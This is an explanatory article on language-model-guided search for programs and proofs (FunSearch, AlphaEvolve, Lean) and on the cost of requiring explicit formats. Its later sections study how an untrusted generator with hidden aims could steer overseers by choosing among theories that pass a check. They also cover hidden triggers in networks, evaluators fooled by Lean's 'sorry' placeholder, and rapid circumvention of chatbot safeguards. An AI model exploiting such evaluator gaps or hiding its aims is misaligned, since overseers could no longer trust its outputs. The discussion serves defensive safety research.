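# Language-Model-Guided Search for Programs and Proofs, and What Explicit Formats Cost

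## Background: generators, evaluators and the cost of explicit formats

Language-model-guided search produces programs, formulas, mathematical constructions and formal proofs. A neural network, usually a language model, writes candidates, and a separate program runs or checks each one. The network is the generator, the checking program is the evaluator, and the final output is the artifact. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which works this way. The later systems AlphaEvolve, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof do too.

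The artifact is written in an explicit format, a language whose parts have stated meanings, such as code, equations or formal logic. People can read it and argue about it line by line. A trained network instead stores knowledge in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers with no stated meaning. But systems built from explicit knowledge have usually performed worse than networks once data and computing power grew. It is an open question whether search with a language model changes that.

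### A small case: cap sets on a 3-by-3 grid

The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, on a grid where each coordinate takes only three values. In two dimensions, the grid is a tic-tac-toe board of nine points, from (0,0) to (2,2). Lines may wrap around from one edge to the opposite one. Davis and Maclagan show in *The Card Game Set* that three different points lie on a line exactly when each coordinate sums to zero modulo 3, meaning the total is 0, 3 or 6. For example, (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2) form a line because both coordinates sum to 3, although the points do not look straight on paper. A column from the American Mathematical Society (2015) illustrates this by covering the plane with copies of the board, which makes the wrapped lines straight. The board has 12 lines, which *Partitions of AG(4,3) into Maximal Caps* (2013) lists as three horizontal, three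 vertical and three in each diagonal direction.

FunSearch turns the problem into writing a program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of that program by hand and left the language model to write only the function that gives each point a priority score. The fixed part uses this function to score every point, sorts the points by score, and goes down the list, adding each point that does not complete a line with two points already in the set. The starting version of the function gives every point a score of 0.

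That starting version is easy to run by hand. Let the program take tied points in counting order. It adds (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because the three would form a line, and then adds (1,0) and (1,1). Each of the four remaining points completes some line, so the program returns this set:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | ● | ● | · |
| x = 1 | ● | ● | · |
| x = 2 | · | · | · |

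The evaluator receives only the list of points, not how the program produced it. It tests whether any three of the points form a line. Four points make four triples, and none of these adds up to zero, so the evaluator returns the size of the set, 4. If the program had returned (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), the evaluator would have found that the last three points form a wrapped line and returned no score.

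The search then repeats a cycle. FunSearch picks earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used two programs per prompt. The language model writes a new version, and the evaluator runs it. Programs that crash, run too long or return an invalid set are discarded, and the rest go into the database with their scores. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the search improves only through the programs added to the database.

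In dimension 2, the procedure reaches the maximum of 4 points whatever the priorities, because any three points that are not in a line rule out exactly three others and leave three free. The priorities begin to matter in dimension 3, where the all-zero function yields 8 points and the largest cap has 9. The all-zero function yields 2 to the power n points in dimension n, so in dimension 8 it yields 256, half the size of the record set that FunSearch later found.

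### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Checking one candidate takes much less work than searching through all the possible ones. In dimension 8 the grid has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would face around 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator can check a set of 512 points by going through its 130,816 pairs and looking up whether each pair's third point is also in the set.

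*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap and collects 113 mostly unsolved problems that have it. The NP-complete problems in computer science are a large class of similar problems. A program can measure the quality of a given solution to one of them in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but most researchers believe that no comparably fast method can solve them.

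A language model that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if a fast evaluator checks its output. In the talk *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, says that asking a model directly for the answer does not work because nobody can trust the reply. The FunSearch results took on the order of a million samples from the model, typically with 15 processes writing programs and 150 running them. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that for many problems of interest a single evaluation can take minutes.

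### Three kinds of evaluator

The cap set evaluator computes an exact score. A returned set of 4 points shows that a cap of size 4 exists, however unreliable the generator, but ruling out a cap of size 5 requires a proof. Davis and Maclagan give a short one. No row can hold three points of a cap, so five points would have to be split two, two and one across the three rows. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row. One of them is the row itself, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of those points must then share a line with the lone point, which a cap does not allow.

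A proof checker can evaluate arguments like this. It takes a statement and a proof in formal logic and either accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof covers every case, including the sets that no search has ever looked at. But the checker doesn't measure how close a rejected proof is to being correct. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because their method needs a score that distinguishes a slightly better candidate from a slightly worse one, and they saw no clear way to give partial credit to a failed proof.

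The remaining kind of evaluator measures fit to data. It might score a formula for a physical law by how closely it matches a set of measurements, or a scheduling rule by how well it handles a sample of jobs. The score may be exact for the sample, but people want to know how the formula or rule will do on other cases, and for those the score is only evidence. FunSearch used this kind of evaluator for bin packing (fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, as they arrive). Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved packing rules on one collection of generated instances and then tested them on separate benchmark sets, some with many more items. Without such held-out data, a good score may mean only that the rule suits the instances used in the search.

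Some mathematical checks look exact but are of this type. In many of the problems that Wang and colleagues collected, the task is to find a closed formula for a constant known only numerically. Their evaluator accepts a formula that agrees with the reference value to 20 decimal digits, or to as many digits as they could verify. They regard such a match as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. They show the model at most five significant figures of the constant, so that a formula tuned to the visible digits will probably fail on the hidden ones.

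### Lean and its placeholder

The proof checker in most of the recent work is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof, often with tactics, which are short commands that build the proof step by step. A small core program, the kernel, checks every finished proof against the rules of logic, so an accidental bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Mathematicians have built a shared library, Mathlib, which has over 1.5 million lines, according to the Lean manual.

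Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a page of the library's manual, describes it as a temporary placeholder. Lean warns about it but accepts the file, so a mathematician can outline a long argument first and fill in the steps later. In an automatic search, however, an evaluator that checked only whether the file compiles would accept a proof consisting of the single word "sorry". A theorem can also depend on an earlier one whose proof is missing. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs recommends a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and a gap anywhere in the chain appears in that list as "sorryAx". The chapter also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only validity.

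### The bitter lesson

The case against explicit formats rests largely on history, and its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, the methods that can use more of it come to perform better. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

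In chess, methods that relied on hand-coded human knowledge have been overtaken twice. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, still combined an efficient search with a hand-made heuristic function for judging positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned to judge positions by playing against itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it became stronger than the leading specialised programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and that no one had previously found successful heuristics for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists AlphaZero's speed as 80,000 chess positions a second, against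 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero did not necessarily use less computation, since a network does far more arithmetic on each position.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is closer to science, because the built-in knowledge there was real theory. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used what was known about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation and much less linguistics, and they won. Deep learning later used even more computation and even less linguistics. Statistics drawn from a great deal of speech were more useful for the task than the linguistic knowledge, though that knowledge was not false.

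It is not obvious how the lesson applies to a system like FunSearch. Sutton recommends search and learning, and FunSearch is a large search guided by a large learned model. He objects to building in discoveries, and nobody told FunSearch how to construct large cap sets. But its designers supplied a hand-written skeleton, which is the kind of short-term help Sutton warns about. They found that it improved results but conceded that it may restrict what the search can discover. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that we should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. If much of the world is like that, a short program may be a poor way to represent knowledge of it, however good the search for the program is.

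### Format cost

Format cost is the performance lost by requiring an explicit format, compared with the best unrestricted network given the same data and compute. If the best network scores N on a task, and the best artifact that a search can find on the same budget scores E, the format cost is N − E. The budget should include the generator's own training, because leaving it out would understate the format cost. The cost can be zero or negative. It can also change with scale, and if the bitter lesson holds, it should grow.

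Requiring an explicit format can lower accuracy, as when a readable formula predicts worse than a network. Speech recognition is the clearest example above. The requirement can also lengthen the search, when an artifact of equal quality exists but takes many more attempts to find. Some subjects may not fit the format at all. A Lean proof can begin only after someone has defined every object in the statement, and no one has written usable code that defines what makes a photograph a picture of a cat.

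For cap sets, the comparison between explicit formats and networks barely arises, because the answer is an explicit object in any case. We can still compare one explicit format with another, and here the program did well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe a related construction that takes more than 200,000 vectors to list but only a few lines of code to generate. This is encouraging about programs as a format for highly structured mathematics, but it is not evidence about tasks such as prediction, where a network is a direct alternative.

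*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models available in early 2026 could fill in missing formal proofs, using 1,000 "sorry" placeholders collected from 78 real Lean projects. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 7.8% in a single attempt and 15.4% when given 32 independent attempts at each. Lean's error messages helped more than the additional attempts did, and with up to 16 rounds of revision based on them, the model completed 27.1%. The best system in the study reached 30.3%, and all the approaches together solved 35.7%. The study did not have the same models argue the same steps in ordinary mathematical prose, so it cannot separate failures caused by Lean from failures caused by the mathematics.

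Some AI safety researchers want scientific theories in explicit form even if that format has considerable drawbacks. A network that predicts well may have learned a sound regularity or an accidental one, and its behaviour on untested inputs is hard to establish from its weights. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the verification of design specifications for neural networks notoriously hard. People can examine each assumption of an explicit theory separately, and they can keep using the theory without the network that proposed it. This matters most if the network might be untrustworthy. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for its strictest procedure. In that procedure, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and separate software rechecks the submitted proof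 against it.

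## Theoretical arguments: search cost, overfitting and trust in the proposer

### Levin's universal search

A computer can in principle solve any problem that has an evaluator by trying every possible program. But some programs never stop, and a search that ran programs one at a time would get stuck on the first of these. In 1973 Leonid Levin found that a search can avoid this by running all programs side by side and giving the shorter ones more time.

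*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer. The search starts with a small budget of t steps and gives each program of length L bits t × 2^−L of them. It then doubles the budget and starts again. In a round of 16 steps, a 1-bit program gets 8 steps, a 2-bit program gets 4 and a 3-bit program gets 2. Suppose the only program that solves the problem is 3 bits long and needs 10 steps, including the time to check its answer. It gets 8 steps in the round of 64 and 16 in the round of 128, so the search solves the problem in the round of 128, after at most 254 steps in total.

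In general the search takes at most a small multiple of 2^L × T steps, where T is the time the successful program needs. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, stress that the factor 2^L depends on the length L of the best program, not on the particular instance. Levin search is therefore slower than a specialised solver by at most a constant factor, but that constant can be extremely large. The search also has to check every program's output, so *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes it as useful only for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

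A program of 40 symbols, each from an alphabet of 50, is one of 50^40 possible strings, or about 10^68, and singling it out takes about 226 bits. A computer that tested 10^18 strings a second would need about 10^50 seconds to test them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

### What a language model changes

Levin's rule assigns higher probability to shorter programs. *The New AI* states the rule for any probability distribution P over programs. In a round with budget T, the search tests every program q it can create, run and check in less than P(q) × T steps. P is a prior, a judgement of which programs are likely before any testing. *Gigamachine* (2017) uses a prior that covers only the programs a grammar allows. Ray Solomonoff realised in the 1980s that a prior could come from experience. As Achille and Soatto recount, he observed that a system can reuse parts of its earlier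 solutions, which gives useful new programs a shorter code.

A language model is a prior of this kind. It gives a probability to each next symbol, and multiplying these gives the probability p of the whole program. A program with probability p has a code of −log₂ p bits. If the code averages 0.5 bits per symbol, the model gives the right next symbol a probability of about 71% on average, and the 40-symbol program has a 20-bit code. The model then writes that program about once in a million samples.

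| Bits per symbol | Bits for 40 symbols | Average samples needed | Chance of success in a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 (no model) | 226 | 10^68 | 10^−62 |
| 1 | 40 | 10^12 | one in a million |
| 0.5 | 20 | a million | 61% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1,000 | almost certain |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k for the chance that at least one of k independent samples succeeds. Each sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is far below 1/k, the formula gives roughly kp. Taking ten times as many samples then makes success about ten times as likely, but it remains unlikely if p is small enough.

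The SorryDB results illustrate this. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 7.8% of the missing proofs in a single attempt. If it had had that same chance on every proof, 32 attempts would have completed about 93% of them. It completed 15.4%, so its chance on most of them must have been close to zero. An evaluator that takes little compute does not raise p. All 113 problems that Wang and colleagues collected have such an evaluator, and most leading models still score below 10% on them, although GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results.

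The calculation for a single program is too pessimistic in one respect, because p should include every program that passes. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes a program's text from its behaviour, since different texts can compute the same function. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, to 67 mathematical problems. They point out that many natural programs can generate the same optimal object.

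Graded scores can help much more. At one bit per symbol, the 40-symbol program takes about 10^12 samples if the model has to write it in one go. Suppose instead that the search can reach it in four stages of ten bits each, with a higher score after each stage. Each stage then takes about 1,000 samples, so the whole search takes about 4,000. This saving depends on each intermediate program scoring better than the one before it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does very well when it has a smooth score to climb and sometimes struggles without one.

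Search time also depends on how long each program runs. Achille and Soatto show that sampling programs and running each to the end can have an infinite expected running time, even if every program eventually stops, because rare programs run for so long. Levin search avoids this by giving each program a limited share of the running time. FunSearch does something similar when it discards slow programs, and AlphaEvolve often gives each program a fixed amount of time. At 100 seconds per program, a million evaluations would take one processor more than three years.

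Achille and Soatto also prove a limit on how much a learned prior can speed up search. The logarithm of the greatest speed-up equals the information the training data contain about the solution. In the worked example, the model reduces 226 bits to 20. If the program has no description shorter than 226 bits, the training data must contain about 206 bits of information about it. A language model should therefore help most with programs that recombine known ideas. For a theory unlike anything in its training text, p may be so small that the search is hardly better than Levin's.

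### Two readings of the bitter lesson

Sutton's essay leads to two opposite predictions about these systems. They combine search and learning, so they should keep improving with more computation. But if the required format is built-in human structure, like the phonemes in early speech recognition, it should hold them back as computation grows.

The arithmetic above partly supports the optimistic prediction, though most of the gain comes from learning. Doubling the number of samples lets the search cover only one more bit, while halving the number of bits per symbol reduces the samples needed from 10^12 to a million. The published comparison of the two DeepMind systems, which Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, is consistent with this. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from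 the strongest models. However, AlphaEvolve also rewrites whole files of code and puts more information into its prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

A method that produces explicit artifacts can improve with scale and still fall behind the best network, which also gains from additional computation. The gap narrows only if the explicit artifact improves faster. Rising scores can also come from brute force. Achille and Soatto show that when there is no penalty for time, a system can reach the best possible results without learning anything. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation, which would show whether a search is becoming more efficient or only using more computation.

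The pessimistic prediction is harder to apply to a general programming language. Sutton criticizes computer vision researchers for designing detectors for edges and other specific features by hand. He notes that the networks that replaced these detectors still have convolution built in, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so some very general structure survived. Python is arguably as general as convolution, since it can express any computation, including a neural network with its weights written out as a list of numbers.

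Sampling would not find a program that contains the weights of a large neural network. A billion 16-bit weights take 16 billion bits to write down, and a million samples add only about 20 bits to what the language model already supplies. In practice, the search can find only programs that are short or closely resemble existing code, so using it makes the substantial assumption that the subject has good solutions of this kind. The assumption suits much of mathematics, where Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple, structured objects over messy ones that are merely hard to improve. When an object has no short description, they use AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that searches for it, though they concede that people cannot easily interpret those programs.

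One reply, made in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), is that a theory can be short even when using it is complicated. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. The equations of physics are also short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them can take a compute-intensive simulation or another large network. An explicit format could therefore cover only the theory, while an unrestricted network works out its consequences. The theory could supply unlimited artificial examples for training that network, much as self-play did for Go programs.

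If this is right, explicit theories might have little disadvantage even in subjects where prediction is hard. The evidence for it is thin. Bengio and co-authors acknowledge that systems with an explicit model of their environment have generally done worse when they had to learn the model than when they were given it. Their preferred methods for generating theories have so far worked only on short theories in particular domains. Achille and Soatto's results raise a further difficulty, because the possible gain from learning grows with the complexity of the process that produces the data. Learning can therefore help networks most in the subjects where a short theory is least likely to exist, so the pessimistic prediction is strongest for perception and human behaviour and weakest for mathematics and basic physics.

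### Overfitting: choosing the best of many candidates

When the evaluator measures fit to data, a large search will find some programs that score well by luck. Suppose a million programs each have a true success rate of 70% and make their errors independently. On 10,000 test cases, a typical program's score will miss 70% by about half a percentage point, but the best of the million will score about 72%. The search would pick that program as an improvement, but the program would score only about 70% on new cases.

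Two standard results limit the size of this effect. Take a single candidate whose score on each case lies between 0 and 1, and test it on n held-out cases drawn independently from the same population as the future cases. Hoeffding's inequality states that its average score will miss the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). For N candidates, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk d and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

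ε = √( ln(2N/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, every candidate's held-out score lies within ε of its true average, including the best-scoring candidate's. For a million candidates, 10,000 cases and d = 0.05, ε is about 0.03. For a single candidate it is 0.014, so testing a million only about doubles the margin. Testing a million times as many candidates would raise it to 0.04. Too little data is a bigger problem, because with 100 cases and a million candidates the margin is 0.30.

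These figures assume that the held-out cases were not used in the search. If scores on these cases influence later prompts, the search can adapt to them, and N must count every program the search could have written. Counting all the 40-symbol programs in the earlier example gives a margin of 0.09. For programs of 1,000 symbols, the margin is 0.44, which is too large to be useful. The same problem arises if the held-out cases were in the language model's training data.

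Short programs therefore still have a modest guarantee on reused data. For a network with billions of bits of weights, the same count gives a margin far above 1, which guarantees nothing. But this does not show that networks overfit. A finished network tested on fresh data is a single candidate, so its margin is 0.014, the same as a formula's. An explicit format has no statistical advantage over a network when fresh data are plentiful.

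The margin covers only sampling error, and a change in the world can invalidate the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. Once people are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the car's record will then be a poor guide to its future safety.

A sound proof checker has no such margin. If it accepts a proof, the statement is true, whether the generator tried one proof or a billion. The same goes for an exact score, such as the size of a cap set. This advantage depends on the checker having no flaws, because a large search is likely to find any that exist.

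### Why some safety researchers want explicit outputs

The overfitting bound treats the generator as a source of guesses. Some researchers worry that a powerful generator might have aims its users do not share, and that testing its behaviour would not reveal them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect.

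Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, is a family of designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a limit on the probability that it fails. People don't need to understand the system, or even the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof.

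Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which describe random processes, and that human experts could then audit them. They calculate that if the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe over 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of being safe in the real world.

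They name accurate prediction as one of the main challenges for this plan, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose to list a range of things people might do and prove that the system is safe for all of them. This keeps the model interpretable, but if the range is wide enough, the verifier may be able to approve very few actions.

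Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had earlier proposed building systems entirely from parts with proofs. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, an AI system would write ordinary software, or researchers would extract an algorithm from a trained network. The code, with a proof, would then replace the network in the deployed system or in its most important parts. The proofs would extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the chips' physics. One near-term example is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For general AI systems, the proposal works only if the extracted software performs nearly as well as the network it replaces.

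Bengio and co-authors argue that an AI trained to imitate people or to maximise a reward may acquire goals of its own and hide them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and would only explain and predict. One component would generate theories as explicit statements of cause and effect, and a second would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Making the theories explicit would let people examine the reasons behind a prediction. It would also separate the claim that someone wrote a statement from the claim that the statement is true, a distinction that a model trained to continue text does not have to make. The Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that its methods work at the scale of today's largest models.

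### What the evaluator leaves open

These proposals share the idea that people can use a candidate from an untrusted source if they can check it. But several candidates usually pass the check, and the generator can choose among them. Suppose that 1,024 theories fit the data equally well and cover every possible combination of answers to ten untested yes-or-no questions. The generator can then decide all ten answers by choosing which theory to submit. That choice gives it ten bits of influence, and no test on the existing data would reveal how it had used them.

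The statistical margin adds to this freedom. With a margin of 0.03, an evaluator cannot reliably rank two theories whose scores differ by 0.02, so the generator can also choose among near-ties. Bengio and co-authors raise a related concern about their own design, that a hidden agent could use the "degrees of freedom" to influence the world if several answers were equally correct. They therefore want a training objective that gives each question exactly one correct probability. A search that returns one of many passing theories lacks this protection.

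The objection has much less force against a proof of a fixed statement. If a theorem has 1,024 valid proofs, they all establish the same statement, and people who rely on the theorem use only that statement, so the choice of proof cannot mislead them about it. The generator could still fail to deliver a proof that it was able to find, and it would have real influence if it also wrote the formal statement or chose which theorems to prove. By contrast, people rely on a theory fitted to data for its predictions about new cases, and the evaluator has not checked those predictions.

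Verified software lies between these cases. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating a program from one language to another, with a proof that the new version does the same thing and lacks certain kinds of security hole. Many translations would satisfy that specification, and the generator is free to choose among them. They might differ in speed or in kinds of security hole that the specification doesn't cover.

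### Ways to limit the generator's choice

A natural remedy is to prefer the shortest theory that fits the data. Bengio and co-authors do this by halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable a priori, and an elaborate hidden plan would need far more than ten bits. They add that such a plan would probably make the theory's predictions worse.

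Preferring shorter theories is a good defence against anything that makes a theory longer, but some misleading changes, such as replacing a 3 with a 4 or reversing an inequality sign, add no length. The length of a theory also depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and co-authors regard the choice of that language as an open question. An evaluator can only pick the shortest theory it receives, so an untrustworthy generator could withhold a shorter, less misleading one. No general procedure can establish that a given program is the shortest possible.

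People could instead give the same problem to a second generator and compare the results. If two generators chose their answers to the ten open questions at random, they would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so agreement would be evidence that the answers were not arbitrary. This reasoning requires the generators to be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate that two safety components, each failing once in 100 cases, fail together once in 10,000. If half of each component's failures came from a shared cause, they would fail together about once in 200. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and any unwanted aims might not be either. Disagreement is more informative because it shows which questions need testing.

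Testing new predictions directly reduces the number of theories the generator can choose from. If there are 1,024 equally plausible theories, an experiment on which half predict "yes" and half predict "no" will eliminate 512 of them, and ten such experiments will leave one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* describes a method for choosing such tests automatically. The method samples many programs from a language model, groups those that behave identically, and uses the remaining uncertainty across the groups to select the next question. Bengio and co-authors also want experiments that are likely to distinguish between competing theories.

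Tests of this kind work badly against rare exceptions. Suppose each of the 1,024 theories follows the same rule except in one unusual case, which is different for each theory. Every test of an unusual case then eliminates only one theory, and it could take 1,023 tests to find the right one. The preference for short programs helps because an exception makes a program longer. The program needs about ten bits to single out one case in 1,024, plus a few more to specify what happens there. A person reading the program might also notice the exception, if the code is short enough to read. There is no equally simple check for a trigger hidden in the weights of a network.

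Neither method helps when two theories are equally short and differ only where nobody can experiment. For example, two laws might agree at every temperature a laboratory can reach and diverge beyond that range. If only one of two equally good theories predicts that an action is harmful, Bengio and co-authors would put the probability of harm at one half instead of choosing between the theories. The decision still depends on the generator unless someone has proposed both theories.

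## Demonstrations in program search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use code evolution, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier programs and the evaluator's scores determine which programs are kept. Most of the evidence for them comes from demonstrations, in which the developers choose a problem, run the system and compare its best result with the best previously known.

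### FunSearch's separate populations

If all of FunSearch's programs competed in one pool, descendants of a single early success could fill it. The search would then stall if no small rewrite of them scored higher.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, which all start with a copy of the same initial program. To build a prompt, FunSearch takes two programs from a randomly chosen island. It stores the resulting new program on the same island. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. Each emptied island then restarts with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

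FunSearch chooses a program within an island in two steps. It first groups the programs that have identical scores on every input, such as the same cap size in each dimension tested. It picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature, so a group that scores T higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The temperature falls as programs accumulate on the island and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between sampling widely and concentrating on the highest-scoring groups. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs, as Levin's search does, though less strongly.

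The prompt shows the two programs as versions 0 and 1 of the same function and ends with the header of version 2, which the language model completes. The model was Codey, a code-writing version of Google's PaLM 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it made little use of the mathematical context and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs, a few of which contained an interesting idea. If they are right, much of the success came from how programs were selected rather than from the model's understanding of cap sets.

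### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch matched the largest known caps in dimensions 3 to 7 and found a 512-point cap in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to dimension 6, so FunSearch could not have beaten the known caps in dimensions 3 to 6. The 496-point cap came from a complex combination of lower-dimensional caps, a technique that nobody gave to FunSearch. Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point cap. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding it.

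FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap grows with the dimension. If the largest cap in n dimensions has c points, the nth root of c measures its growth per dimension, and the capacity is the upper limit of these values over all n. The 512-point cap shows that the capacity is at least 2.181, which is below the previously known lower bound of 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small caps into large ones. The first search raised the lower bound to 2.2184. They then noticed a symmetry in the program it had found, restricted the search to symmetric sets, and reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still 2.756. Every run on admissible sets beat the old lower bound, so FunSearch was far more reliable here than on the dimension 8 record.

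In bin packing, FunSearch evolved the rule that chooses a bin for each arriving item. The usual rules are first fit, which chooses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which chooses the fullest bin with enough room. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the number needed if all items were known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
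| OR1, the smallest set in a standard benchmark | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the largest set in the same benchmark | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull-distributed sizes, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull-distributed sizes, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

In the last row, if the lower bound were 10,000 bins, best fit would use 10,379 and FunSearch's rule would use 10,003. FunSearch found the rule for the OR sets using training instances the size of those in OR1, but the rule's lead over best fit was greatest on the largest instances.

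That rule is only a few lines long, and it puts an item in the fullest bin with room for it only when the fit is tight. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives when one bin has room for 35 and another has room for 40. Best fit would put the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15, which may be too small for any later item. FunSearch's rule gives the first bin a score of −41,125 and the second a score of 200, so the item goes in the second and leaves a gap of 20. If the first bin had room for 22 instead, its score would be 19,104 and the item would go there.

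These results support the claim that code evolution can produce useful rules, but first fit and best fit are modest baselines. Both are general-purpose rules, while FunSearch trained on instances similar to the test instances. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that older evolutionary methods without a language model had produced packing rules that beat best fit, but they leave those rules out of their main comparison.

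### What AlphaEvolve added

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that can rewrite much larger programs. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The prompt contains the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and the results of running them. It can also include equations, research papers and advice from the user. The language model can suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database.

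The model usually replies with a list of edits, each giving the exact lines to remove and their replacements. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of the two models used, generates most of the suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones.

Evaluation can take place in stages, with harder tests run only on programs that pass the easier ones. Suppose a one-minute test rejects 90% of programs before a ten-hour test begins. Evaluating a thousand programs then takes about 1,017 hours instead of 10,000. However, the easy tests can reject a program that would have done well on the hard ones. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, although these grades are less reliable than the results of running code.

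Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | entire files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
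| Scores it can optimise | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples than FunSearch, but it does not necessarily use less computation. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program. Five thousand evaluations of that length would take 500,000 hours, while a million evaluations at FunSearch's 20-minute limit would take about 333,000. Both figures are upper limits, and a specialised chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an ordinary processor. Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer attempts, it can be used on problems where each attempt takes a lot of computation.

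### Search mode and generalizer mode

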